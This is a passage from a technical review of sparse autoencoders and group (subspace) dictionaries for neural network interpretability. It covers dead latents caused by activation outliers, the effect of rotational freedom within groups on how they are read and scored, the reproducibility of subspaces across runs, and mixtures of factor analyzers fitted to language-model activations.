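In some networks, a few coordinates take nearly the same large value on every input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this can kill latents before training starts. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation, the score of a latent with encoder direction $w$ is

$$x \cdot w = \bar{x} \cdot w + (x - \bar{x}) \cdot w.$$

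The first term is the same for every input. If it is sufficiently negative, the score never rises above zero and a rectifier always turns the latent off. If it is slightly positive, the latent still scores below latents with a larger first term.

The severity depends on $\rho = \|\bar{x}\|/\|s\|$, where $s$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For randomly initialized latents tested on 100,000 inputs, the predicted shares are

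$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\rho}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t - \frac{4.26}{\rho}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $t$ is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability $k/n$, for $n$ latents. With $\rho = 8$ and 64 of 8,192 latents active, 30% are always negative and 97% never reach the top $k$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\rho$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second.

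The two kinds of dead latents recover at different speeds. On artificial data with $\rho = 20$, latents that had been losing the competition returned within about 200,000 steps, as the winners' scores fell. Latents with negative scores could return only as the learned offset $c$ absorbed the mean, and after 2 million steps it had absorbed only about 90% of it. When Simon and colleagues froze the offset, these latents stayed dead. The auxiliary loss could not revive them either, because it also applies a rectifier.

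Centering the activations, by setting the offset to their mean at the start, avoids the problem. On ESM3, a protein model with $\rho$ of about 8 at the layer tested, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with the auxiliary loss. With centering, the share stayed near zero. A centered SAE with 2,048 latents detected 100 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentered one with 8,192 latents.

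Signed groups selected by norm cannot die from negative scores, because a strongly negative coordinate raises the norm as much as a positive one. They can still lose the competition for selection, because groups whose subspaces lie close to $\bar{x}$ have large norms on every input. Repeating the calculation for groups of dimension 6, with 20 of 4,096 groups active as in SASA and $\rho = 8$, suggests that about 97% of groups would never be active at initialization, compared with about 98% of units in a flat rectified SAE with the same fraction active. If groups recovered as fast as the flat latents did in the artificial test, they would need more than the 73,000 steps in SASA's GPT-2 run.

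This risk is probably small for SASA's language models. GPT-2 has $\rho$ below 1, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. DINOv3, the main test model for BSFs, was among the models with the most dead latents. That result may not apply directly to the BSF experiments, since death rates vary between layers and Fel and colleagues used the final layer of a small version of DINOv3. But the Grassmannian BSF has no offset that could learn the mean, so some groups have to represent the mean unless the activations are centered beforehand.

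Centering subtracts the average activation over all inputs. This vector is the same whatever units come after it, so centering should work for groups without modification. SASA's layer normalization is not a substitute, because it subtracts the average of each activation's own coordinates.

Centering also leaves low-rank activations low-rank. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were still dead at initialization after centering. Whitening, which rescales all principal components to equal variance, eliminated these dead latents. In group dictionaries, however, whitening may make the code's norm depend on position along a circle, because it stretches the circle into an ellipse if the circle's two directions started with different total variances.

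### Initializing groups

The Vanilla BSF's transpose initialization seems to keep groups alive because each group starts by writing back part of what it read, which lowers the error from the first step if the scale is right. If a group's encoder and decoder are unrelated, the group reads one part of the activation and writes in a random direction. Adding a random vector of length $\ell$ raises the expected squared error by $\ell^2$, so training shortens the group's codes, and the lower norm can push the group out of the selection.

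The encoder's initial scale needs attention because the Vanilla BSF limits the squared lengths of a group's directions to a total of 1. If a group has $b$ perpendicular directions of equal length, each has length $1/\sqrt{b}$. Encoding and decoding each apply this factor, so an unscaled group returns only $1/b$ of the activation's projection onto its subspace. Multiplying the encoder by $b$ restores the full projection. Scaling every group by the same factor doesn't change which groups have the largest norms, so it mainly helps the initial reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that the encoder's initial scale made no difference in flat SAEs that used the transpose initialization.

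The Grassmannian BSF keeps its encoder tied to its orthonormal directions, so no group can raise its norm by lengthening its encoder. This removes one way for early winners to crowd out the rest, though it may also slow recovery from a large mean. In the flat experiments, dead latents returned when the winners reduced their scores, but a Grassmannian group can reduce its score relative to others only by turning away from the mean.

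### Auxiliary losses for groups

The published versions of the auxiliary loss, which trains inactive units to reconstruct the missing part $r$, differ in which units they train.

| | Gao and colleagues (flat) | Dalili and Mahdavi (SASA) | Fel and colleagues (BSF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units trained | dead latents | single coordinates of idle groups | groups ranked just below the active ones |
| Condition | inactive for 10 million tokens | inactive for 100 steps on GPT-2, 1,000 on Mistral-7B | none |
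| Number per input | typically 512 | up to 384 on GPT-2, 256 on Mistral-7B | $k$ groups |
| Weight in the loss | typically 1/32 | 1 | $1/k$ |

In the BSF version, with 16 active groups, the groups ranked 17th to 32nd by norm reconstruct $r$. This gives a gradient to groups that narrowly miss selection, whether or not they are dead, but a group that never reaches the top 32 still gets none. Gao and colleagues' version gives a gradient only to dead latents, and it can reach one however low it ranks among all latents, as long as it ranks high enough among the dead ones.

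Dalili and Mahdavi also restrict the loss to idle units, but they select coordinates individually. For each input, the loss trains the idle coordinates with the largest values, which may include only one of a dead group's six coordinates. The group's directions could therefore learn from different inputs and represent unrelated features when they become active again. The rule also ranks coordinates by signed value, so it skips large negative ones even though SASA's codes can be negative. No published experiment compares this method with one that revives whole groups.

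SASA may depend on its auxiliary loss more than the BSFs do. SASA's rank penalty also applies to inactive groups, where it mainly shrinks their encoders. Without an auxiliary gradient, a dead group's encoder would therefore keep shrinking, making the group even less likely to activate.

A larger dictionary would also need a longer waiting period. In 100 steps on GPT-2, an average SASA group is active about 2,000 times, so a group with no activations is almost certainly dead or very rarely active. With a million groups and the same batch size, the average falls to about eight. A live group with a tenth of the average rate would then have a 44% chance of being counted as dead.

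### Dead groups in published dictionaries

Few papers report how many groups died. Jerpelea and Ananthram found 1 dead group among the 8,192 in a crosscoder for DINOv3 and CLIP. The two models shared 4,096 of the groups, and each had 2,048 of its own. The crosscoder explained 71% of the variance in DINOv3 and 66% in CLIP. Fel and colleagues say that transpose initialization prevents most dead groups, but they don't give a percentage. These results suggest that dead groups are manageable in dictionaries with several thousand groups, but they give little indication of what would happen with a million, where the average group would receive much less gradient.

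Another remedy changes the selection rule. The BSF for the language model Qwen3-8B described online in *bsf_071226* adds an adjustable bias to every group's norm before selecting 16 of 2,048 groups. Training raises the bias of groups that are active on fewer than 0.01% of tokens and lowers it for those active on more than half. A group with norm 4.8 and bias 0.3 can thus displace one with norm 5 and no bias. The displaced group would usually have reduced the error more on that input, so the rule gives up some accuracy to keep rare groups learning. The bias remains after training, so the finished dictionary also loses some accuracy this way.

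A low death count doesn't guarantee useful groups. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the auxiliary loss left fewer dead latents than their initialization did at the largest sizes but gave worse reconstruction, so the revived latents contributed little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about Gao and colleagues' figure of 7% dead latents, which measures how much of the dictionary is in use. Further tests are needed to tell whether the live latents match the model's features.

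### Groups that use few of their dimensions

Fel and colleagues measure partial collapse by utilization, a group's effective rank divided by $b$. It is 1 if the codes vary equally in all $b$ dimensions and $1/b$ if they lie on a line. In the DINOv3 sweep, utilization fell as $b$ grew. At $b = 16$, it was 0.6 to 0.66 (about 10 dimensions) for the Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs and 0.17 (fewer than 3 dimensions) for the Group Lasso BSF.

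Low utilization can mean that a group misses part of its feature, or that the feature has fewer dimensions than the group. Suppose a group of dimension 3 represents a circle but its codes vary only along the horizontal axis. Its utilization is 1/3, and it misses half of the circle's variance. A group of the same dimension that perfectly represents a straight-line feature also has a utilization of 1/3. Only the first group has collapsed harmfully, because it leaves part of its feature to the residual or to other groups. The average stable rank on DINOv3 was about 3. If DINOv3's features really have about three dimensions, the right utilization at $b = 16$ would be near 0.19, close to the value for Group Lasso.

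High utilization can be misleading too. Without the rank penalty, SASA's groups for one-dimensional artificial features had an effective rank of 7.1, and the extra dimensions did not belong to the matched feature. Some of the 10 dimensions that Vanilla and Grassmannian groups use on DINOv3 may also hold noise or parts of other features.

Fel and colleagues attribute the low utilization of Group Lasso to its shrinkage. The soft threshold alone doesn't explain it, since it shortens a code without changing its direction. Shrinkage could lower utilization if the decoder is also limited. If the Group Lasso BSF limits its decoder like the Vanilla BSF, 16 perpendicular directions of equal length each have length 1/4, and a contribution of length $t$ needs a code of norm $4t$. A group with a single direction of length 1 needs a code of norm only $t$. The penalty on code norms would then favor groups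 that concentrate on few directions, much as SASA's rank penalty does.

The effective rank of the codes also depends on the length of each decoder direction. The Grassmannian BSF fixes each of these lengths, while the Vanilla BSF limits only their total. Measuring the rank of the contributions $z_g D_g$ instead of the codes would put all variants on the same scale.

Requiring a group's decoder directions to be orthonormal prevents one form of collapse, because the directions can't become parallel. A Grassmannian group therefore always spans $b$ dimensions, even if its codes barely vary in some of them. SASA fixes the length of each direction but not the angles between directions, so two directions in a group can still coincide, as they did in the LessWrong experiments.

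A researcher can find harmful collapse by examining the residual on inputs where the group is active. If the residual still varies with the feature's value, as it would for the circle with only a horizontal coordinate, the group is missing part of the feature. If other groups reconstruct the missing part, the feature has split, and the residual may not show the loss. The Group Lasso BSF's residual takes more bits to encode than those of the other variants. This could indicate lost dimensions, but shortened codes also leave part of each feature in the residual, even when no dimension is missing. Refitting the active groups' codes by least squares would remove the effect of shortening and show how much of the error comes from collapse.

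## Rotational freedom inside a group

Even when a group spans exactly the right subspace, the decoder can use infinitely many sets of $b$ directions to span it, because the reconstruction depends on the subspace and not on the directions chosen. This freedom does little harm to training. It mainly affects how researchers interpret a group, score it, or compare it with groups from another run.

### Rotations that leave the loss unchanged

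Let $Q$ be an orthogonal $b \times b$ matrix (a rotation or reflection), so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Rotate a group's directions, and its encoder to match:

$$D_g \to QD_g, \qquad W_g \to W_gQ^\top, \qquad z_g \to z_gQ^\top.$$

If the encoder has an offset, the offset rotates too. The group's contribution becomes $z_gQ^\top QD_g = z_gD_g$, and the squared norm of $z_g$ becomes $z_gQ^\top Qz_g^\top = \|z_g\|^2$, so neither changes. TopK and the soft threshold depend only on group norms, so the same groups stay active and the reconstruction error does not change.

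A group with perpendicular unit directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ and code $(3, 4)$ contributes $3e_1 + 4e_2$. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_2 - e_1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the code becomes about $(4.95, 0.71)$. The contribution and the code's norm of 5 stay the same, but the first coordinate's share of the squared norm rises from 36% to 98%.

Other measures of a code's size change with the rotation. The sum of absolute values falls from 7 to 5.66, and the largest coordinate rises from 4 to 4.95. A rule that selected groups by largest coordinate would rank this group below a group with code $(4.5, 0)$ before the rotation and above it afterwards. Fel and colleagues point out that a penalty applied to each group separately is unaffected by rotation only if it depends solely on the group's Euclidean norm.

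A rotation in $b$ dimensions has $b(b-1)/2$ independent angles, which is 1 for $b = 2$, 15 for $b = 6$ and 120 for $b = 16$. In a flat dictionary with signed codes, the only corresponding freedom is the choice of sign for each latent.

### Why the scale has to be fixed

For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $D_g$ by $AD_g$ and $z_g$ by $z_gA^{-1}$ also leaves the group's contribution $z_gD_g$ unchanged. But unless $A$ is orthogonal, this changes the group norm for some codes and can therefore change which groups are selected.

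Suppose the group represents a circle of radius 5. Halving the length of the second direction doubles the second coordinate, so $(3, 4)$ becomes $(3, 8)$ and its norm rises from 5 to 8.5. The code $(5, 0)$ keeps its norm of 5. A competing group with norm 6 would have outranked the original group everywhere on the circle, but it outranks the rescaled group on only a quarter of it. The group is now active for some values of the feature and inactive for others, although its contribution at each point is the same as before.

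Published dictionaries use several rules to prevent this.

| Dictionary | Rule | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | the squared lengths of a group's directions add up to at most 1 | all rotations, unequal stretching, shortening the whole group |
| SASA | every direction has length 1 | the angles between directions, and some rotations |
| Grassmannian BSF | directions are orthonormal and the encoder is tied to them | all rotations |
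| BSF for robot models | selection uses the code's norm times the decoder's size | all rotations, unequal stretching |

Fel and colleagues introduced the Vanilla BSF's limit to stop norms from drifting and corrupting the selection. This upper limit stops a decoder from growing while its codes shrink, but a group could still halve the lengths of its directions and double its codes, which would double its norm. The Group Lasso BSF's penalty on norms discourages this, but the Vanilla BSF has no such penalty. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* corrects for it by multiplying each norm by $\|D_g\|_F$, the square root of the directions' summed squared lengths, so that this rescaling leaves the score unchanged.

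SASA's rule fixes the lengths of a group's directions but not the angles between them. If two directions of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, a contribution of length 5 has a code of norm 4.1 when it points midway between them and 7.1 when it points perpendicular to that midway line. The rule also removes part of the rotational freedom, because replacing non-perpendicular directions with rotated combinations of them usually changes their lengths. With two such directions, only quarter turns and reflections remain. With six, a typical group keeps 10 of its 15 free angles.

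Orthonormal directions remove the scale problem completely, because the norm of the code then equals the length of the contribution. Gradient steps break orthonormality, so Fel and colleagues restore it with a QR decomposition, which replaces a group's directions with an orthonormal set spanning the same subspace. They found that doing this every 20 steps was enough, because the groups drift slowly. If two directions had drifted to a cosine of 0.02, norms would be off by about 1%. The tied encoder rotates with the decoder, so every rotation is still allowed.

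SASA's rank penalty fixes neither rotation nor scale, because it depends only on the product $W_gD_g$, which is the same for every invertible $A$. Dalili and Mahdavi note that the nuclear norm of this product equals the smallest value of $\frac{1}{2}(\|W_g\|_F^2 + \|D_g\|_F^2)$ among all encoders and decoders with that product. Penalizing this sum directly would therefore also discourage lopsided scaling, but it would still allow rotation, which changes neither term.

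### What the freedom does to training

Rotating a group doesn't change the loss, so the loss surface has one flat direction for each free angle. A dictionary with 4,096 Grassmannian groups of dimension 6 and 768-dimensional activations has 61,440 flat directions, compared with about 19 million decoder weights. Training cannot get stuck along a flat direction, because every point on it has the same loss, and rotation turns a group's directions only within that group's subspace. Rotation therefore does not explain why features split between groups in some runs of the Manifold Zoo and not in others.

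The optimizer can still favor some bases over others. Adam scales each weight's step by that weight's past gradients, so two runs that start from rotated copies of the same group can take different paths. SASA's auxiliary loss also depends on the basis, because it picks single coordinates. Neither effect is a reason to expect the final directions to line up with anything meaningful in the feature.

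A group may rotate between two checkpoints without changing what it reconstructs, but a weight-by-weight comparison would make this look like learning. Such rotations can also make averaging the weights harmful. If two copies of a two-dimensional group differ by a quarter turn, averaging their encoders and decoders gives a group that returns only half of the original contribution.

An $\ell_1$ penalty on the coordinates inside each group would select a basis, since it changes under rotation. But it would also reintroduce the penalty on individual coordinates that, in Dalili and Mahdavi's analysis, encourages flat SAEs to split features.

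### Reading a group without relying on its coordinates

In a group that represents the weekdays, the first coordinate might separate Monday from Thursday in one run and Tuesday from Friday in another. Labels for individual coordinates would therefore describe the basis that training happened to reach. The group's norm, contribution and subspace do not depend on that basis.

Fel and colleagues use the norm to map where a feature is present in an image. To see how the feature varies, they collect the group's contributions $z_gD_g$ over many patches and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions with the most variance. They color each patch by its first three components. Rotation and stretching don't affect the method because they leave the contributions unchanged. One DINOv3 group covers cabbage and cauliflower. When the researchers generated images to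 match points along a path through its contributions, the images changed smoothly from leaves to florets.

PCA gives a reproducible basis only when the variances differ. On an evenly covered circle, every direction in the plane has the same variance, so sampling noise determines the axes. Each component's sign is also arbitrary, so the same color can mean different things in two runs. If a group has merged two independent features of equal variance, PCA may return mixtures of them. Searching for a rotation that makes the coordinates independent, as in the irreducibility test of Engels and colleagues, would suit that case better. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace does not provide an interpretable coordinate system, and that they often interpret groups by inspecting them manually.

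With labeled data, a researcher can instead fit a direction inside the group. For each ImageNet class, Fel and colleagues used logistic regression to find the direction in each group that best detects the class, then kept the best group. Rotating the group's basis rotates the fitted direction with it, so the predictions stay the same. Groups detected classes better than flat latents at every sparsity level, but some of that advantage may come from the fitting, since a flat latent has no direction to adjust.

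Interventions can also act on the whole subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral-7B prompts that repeat a sentence and stop just before a month name. Without intervention, the model assigned month names a total probability of 86.1%. Removing the activation's component in the month group's subspace at the earlier mention of the month lowered this to 40.9%. Removing the component in the weekday group's subspace instead left it at 84.7%. This operation uses the projector onto the subspace, which is the same in every basis.

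A single text label for a whole group loses some detail. In an automated test, a language model wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict where the unit would be active. The predictions were 83.2% accurate for SASA's groups and 86.3% to 88.4% for flat latents. Dalili and Mahdavi measured a group's activity by the length of its contribution, so a single description had to cover every value of the feature.

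### Scoring coordinates and scoring groups

Only one of Dalili and Mahdavi's two absorption tests, the family test, is independent of the basis chosen within each group, because it scores whole groups. The first-letter test scores single coordinates, which change with the basis.

Suppose a group contributes a vector of length 5 along the direction that indicates "starts with S". If one of the group's coordinates points in that direction, it accounts for the whole contribution and the test finds no absorption. After a 45-degree rotation, two coordinates each contribute 2.5 along that direction. They rise and fall together, so the second doesn't improve detection and the test keeps only one as the letter's main latent. It then counts the other as absorbing half of the feature, although the dictionary's reconstruction is unchanged.

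With 24,576 directions and 120 active coordinates, SASA had a mean first-letter absorption of 11.3%, while the flat SAEs ranged from 21.7% to 37.5%. With half as many directions, it did slightly worse than a flat TopK SAE (15.1% against 13.8%), and it also did worse with twice as many (16.6% against 13.2%). Since a group's coordinates have no reason to line up with letters, the test probably overstates SASA's absorption, and the scoring may explain the two worse results. Repeating the test after randomly rotating each group and its encoder would show how much the score depends on the basis.

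The same distinction matters for probes, simple classifiers trained on a dictionary's codes. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M on its own output for five generations and fine-tuned flat SAEs to keep up with the changing model. Fine-tuning largely restored reconstruction and the accuracy of probes that used all latents, but probes limited to the best few latents remained less accurate than in a control trained on real text. The researchers use a linear autoencoder to explain how this can happen. Rotating its code preserves the reconstruction and the accuracy of any probe on the full code, but can spread information over more coordinates. This explanation is only an analogy for flat SAEs, because selecting single latents breaks the rotational symmetry, though it holds exactly for the coordinates inside an active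 group.

### Whether subspaces reproduce better than directions

Researchers usually compare two flat SAEs by pairing latents with similar directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7. This method can fail badly for groups. If two runs learn the same six-dimensional subspace, but with orthonormal bases that are randomly rotated relative to each other, on average only about 48% of the directions in one run would have a partner in the other with an absolute cosine above 0.7. For an eight-dimensional subspace ($b = 8$), the share would be about 29%.

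Principal angles compare the subspaces directly. If $D_g$ and $D'_h$ are orthonormal bases of two groups, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $D_gD_h'^\top$. Rotating either basis leaves the cosines unchanged, and they all equal 1 when the subspaces coincide. Their mean square is a convenient summary. Its expected value for random subspaces is $b/d$, which is 0.008 at SASA's size on GPT-2. It also equals the overlap between the projectors $D_g^\top D_g$ and $D_h'^\top D'_h$, divided by $b$.

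Unused dimensions can make this score misleadingly low. If two groups of dimension 6 hold the same circle but their other four directions are unrelated, the mean square is only about 1/3. When comparing groups within one dictionary, Dalili and Mahdavi avoid this by keeping only the principal directions that explain 90% of each group's output variance. However, they report only the largest cosine, which would be 1 even if two groups shared just one direction.

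Most evidence on reproducibility in real networks concerns flat SAEs. In *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve differential equations, directions from different seeds had a low mean cosine of about 0.35 after matching. The runs may have found different features, or they may have represented the same subspaces with different directions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to tell these apart. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 activations from GPT-2, using a billion tokens. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. All runs used the same activations in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. For each latent, they counted how many other runs contained a direction whose cosine with it was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They classed 52.2% of latents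 as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 9.8% as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

The unstable latents occupied a similar region of activation space in each run, although their individual directions differed. The effective rank of these directions was 59% to 65% of the activation's dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The strongest directions of variation among one run's unstable latents explained another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own did. A classifier trained in one run to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions worked almost as well in other runs.

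Gerasimov and colleagues showed that a shared subspace can make latents unstable across runs. They built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

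These results fit the rotational account, but they do not show that small groups would reproduce. The shared region in GPT-2 has an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions, whereas a SASA group has six dimensions. Some of the difference in rank between stable and unstable latents would also appear with random directions, because there are about a fifth as many unstable latents. The unstable latents also matter little for reconstruction. Removing four times as many of them as stable latents, to allow for their lower frequency, still harmed reconstruction much less.

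The sparsity rule also affects stability. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5.3% to 11.8%. SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty had almost no unstable latents, as one might expect from a penalty that depends on the basis, but they reconstructed less accurately.

Too little data can also make directions differ between runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did, even though reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier. More data did not remove all of the instability in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

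Ghosh and colleagues prove that directions from two runs converge as data increases if every minimum of the loss has the same directions, up to their order. Group dictionaries with $b > 1$ violate this condition whenever the directions within a group can rotate freely. More data can make their subspaces agree, but not the individual directions within them.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for subspaces shared between runs and did not find them. They examined five latents from a model that predicts protein structures. Four respond to zinc-binding sites and one to a motif in kinase enzymes, and none had a close match in other runs. If the runs had learned different bases of the same subspaces, comparing the subspaces should have shown agreement, but the mean score was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that detect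 amino acids. The sample is small, and the result depends on how the researchers grouped latents into subspaces.

The direct evidence on group dictionaries comes from artificial data, where groups from Jerpelea and Ananthram's ten runs mostly matched one to one. To test whether this holds for real activations, one could train several group dictionaries on the same activations, drop unused dimensions, and compare the principal angles between their groups.

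## Training mixtures of local subspaces and of small autoencoders

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) also describes activations with low-dimensional subspaces, but it assigns each activation to one subspace instead of summing contributions from several. Each subspace applies only near one point in activation space. Training therefore has to divide the space into regions and find the directions in which activations vary within each one.

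### The model

An MFA is a procedure for generating activations at random. With $G$ components of rank $b$, it generates one activation as follows:

1. Pick a component $g$ with probability $\pi_g$. These weights add up to 1.
2. Draw a code $z$ of $b$ independent standard normal numbers, multiply it by the component's loadings $\Lambda_g$ (a stack of $b$ directions), and add the result to the component's mean $\mu_g$.
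3. Add independent noise to every coordinate, with the variances listed in a diagonal matrix $\Psi$.

In symbols,

$$x = \mu_g + z\Lambda_g + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

Activations from one component form a Gaussian cloud around $\mu_g$ with covariance $\Sigma_g = \Lambda_g^\top \Lambda_g + \Psi$, and the density of the whole mixture is

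$$p(x) = \sum_{g} \pi_g\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_g, \Sigma_g).$$

Rotating a component's loadings leaves the model unchanged, as in a group dictionary, but rescaling them changes it because each number in the code always has variance 1.

To decompose a given activation, the model works backwards. Bayes' rule gives the responsibility of each component, which is the probability that it produced the activation:

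$$q_g(x) = \frac{\pi_g\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_g, \Sigma_g)}{\sum_h \pi_h\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_h, \Sigma_h)}.$$

Each component also estimates the code, on the assumption that it alone produced the activation:

$$\hat z_g = (x - \mu_g)\Psi^{-1}\Lambda_g^\top \left(I + \Lambda_g \Psi^{-1}\Lambda_g^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

This estimate shrinks codes toward zero. If the noise is equal in all coordinates, a direction in which the loadings contribute nine times the noise variance keeps 90% of its length. The reconstruction averages the components' estimates, weighted by responsibility:

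$$\hat x = \sum_g q_g(x)\,\big(\mu_g + \hat z_g \Lambda_g\big).$$

When activations have thousands of coordinates, one component usually has almost all the responsibility. Suppose two components have equal weights and the same covariance. The first fits a 4,096-dimensional activation with a squared error that matches the noise, and the second's squared error is 1% larger. Their log-densities then differ by $4{,}096 \times 0.01/2 \approx 20.5$, so the second component's responsibility is about 800 million times smaller. Fel and colleagues found that keeping only the component with the highest responsibility hardly changed an MFA's reconstruction.

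### Fitting it to language models

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two layers of each model and with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components. They set the rank of every component to 10 as a compromise between capturing local variation and keeping training practical. They trained each MFA on 100 million activations on text from The Pile, a large public collection. With one mean and ten loadings per component, the largest MFAs contain 352,000 vectors, or about 1.4 billion numbers for Llama.

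Shafran and colleagues first ran K-means, an algorithm that divides points into clusters around their averages, on a random sample of 4 million activations. They used the cluster averages as the initial means and started all components with equal weights, random loadings and a noise variance of 1. They then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters together, minimizing the average of $-\log p(x)$. The classic algorithm for the model, which Ghahramani and Hinton published in 1996, instead alternates between computing responsibilities and using them to refit each component.

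Adding components also leaves less data for each one. With 1,000 components, 100 million activations provide an average of 100,000 per component. With 32,000 components, the average falls to 3,125, while each component has about 45,000 parameters to fit on Llama. The K-means sample provides an average of only 125 activations per cluster when there are 32,000 clusters.

### Empty and collapsed components

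A mixture component can become empty for much the same reason that a group dies. The gradient of the loss with respect to a component's mean is

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log p(x))}{\partial \mu_g} = -\,q_g(x)\,(x - \mu_g)\,\Sigma_g^{-1},$$

so an activation moves a component only in proportion to its responsibility. A component that fits every activation slightly worse than some competitor gets almost no gradient. Its weight also falls, because the likelihood is highest when each weight equals the component's average responsibility, and a lower weight reduces the responsibility further.

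Initializing the means with K-means helps prevent components from starting without a cluster of activations. All components begin with the same weight and noise, and their loadings are drawn in the same way, so the component with the nearest mean tends to have the highest responsibility for an activation. Each component therefore starts with roughly the cluster that K-means found for it. A mean drawn at random may instead lie far from all activations, leaving its component without a cluster.

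Shafran and colleagues compared K-means with two ways to initialize the means that take less compute. One used randomly chosen activations as the means, and the other drew the means from a normal distribution. They counted the steps until the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 and measured the distances between the learned means.

| Initial means | Steps to converge | Distance between means (average ± standard deviation) |
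|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 143.8 ± 106.2 |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108.3 ± 65.4 |
| Normal distribution | 38,880 | 71.9 ± 10.3 |

Starting from K-means reached the best likelihood, although the step count doesn't include the time K-means takes. Starting from random activations scales more easily to very large datasets but ended in worse minima. The researchers suggest redrawing any means that start too close together. Starting from a normal distribution was slowest and often ended in poor solutions.

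The means in this last case stayed at nearly equal distances from each other. Random points in thousands of dimensions are also nearly equidistant, so many components may have received little gradient and stayed close to where they started. The comparison can't confirm this because it measures the spacing of the means, not the number of empty components.

A Gaussian mixture can also fail by shrinking a component onto a single activation. If each component had its own noise, a component centered exactly on one activation could raise its density there without limit by reducing its variance. In 4,096 dimensions, each halving of the standard deviation adds $4{,}096 \ln 2 \approx 2{,}839$ to the log-density at that point. The likelihood then has no maximum, and training can collapse components this way instead of fitting them to useful regions.

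The MFAs for Gemma and Llama avoid this by sharing one $\Psi$ among all components. No component can be narrower than the shared noise, and reducing the noise to suit one activation would worsen the fit for millions of others. Fel and colleagues write the model with separate noise for each component, which removes this protection. The drawback of sharing is that the same noise has to suit both tight and loose regions.

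Components can specialize in very few contexts even when they share noise. Some components in the trained MFAs cover a single token, such as "National". For that token, the loadings separate its uses in the names of sports leagues, committees and historic registers. Other components cover a broad theme such as film genres. In Gemma, the share of narrow components grew with the number of components, while in Llama most components remained broad even at 32,000.

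### Reconstruction with more components

Shafran and colleagues measured the mean squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia and compared the MFAs with published flat SAEs.

| Model and layer | Flat SAE | MFA, 1,000 components | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
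| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

They conclude that SAEs reconstruct better in every setting, but in their results the MFAs do better at Llama's layer 8 and, with 32,000 components, at Gemma's layer 18. The advantage at Llama's layer 8 is probably not real. K-means with only 1,000 averages reached an error of 0.007 there, less than a third of the SAE's, so the SAE may have been poorly matched to these activations or failed badly on a few large ones.

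The loadings clearly reduce error. Replacing each activation with its nearest K-means average gave errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as those of an MFA with the same number of components. At Gemma's layer 6, an MFA with 1,000 components used about a third as many vectors as K-means with 32,000 clusters and did about as well.

However, adding components reduces the error slowly. At the same layer, each doubling lowered the error by about 6.5% between 1,000 and 8,000 components and by about 5.5% between 8,000 and 32,000. If each further doubling lowered it by 5.5%, the MFA would need more than a million components to match the SAE. Those components would contain about 14 million vectors, compared with about 65,000 decoder directions in the SAE.

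More components also didn't consistently improve steering, in which the researchers push an activation toward a component's mean and observe how the model's text changes. They suggest that extra components mainly split broad concepts. Of 670 components from the 8,000-component MFAs, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors. For example, separate components for happiness and surprise belong to a neighborhood of emotions.

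The researchers reassemble such a concept by linking components whose means lie close together. For flat SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues consider the directions of latents a poor guide to which ones belong to the same manifold, so they group latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another. That approach would be hard to apply to an MFA, because nearly all pairs of its components exclude each other, whether or not their concepts are related.

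### Why a mixture is not a sum

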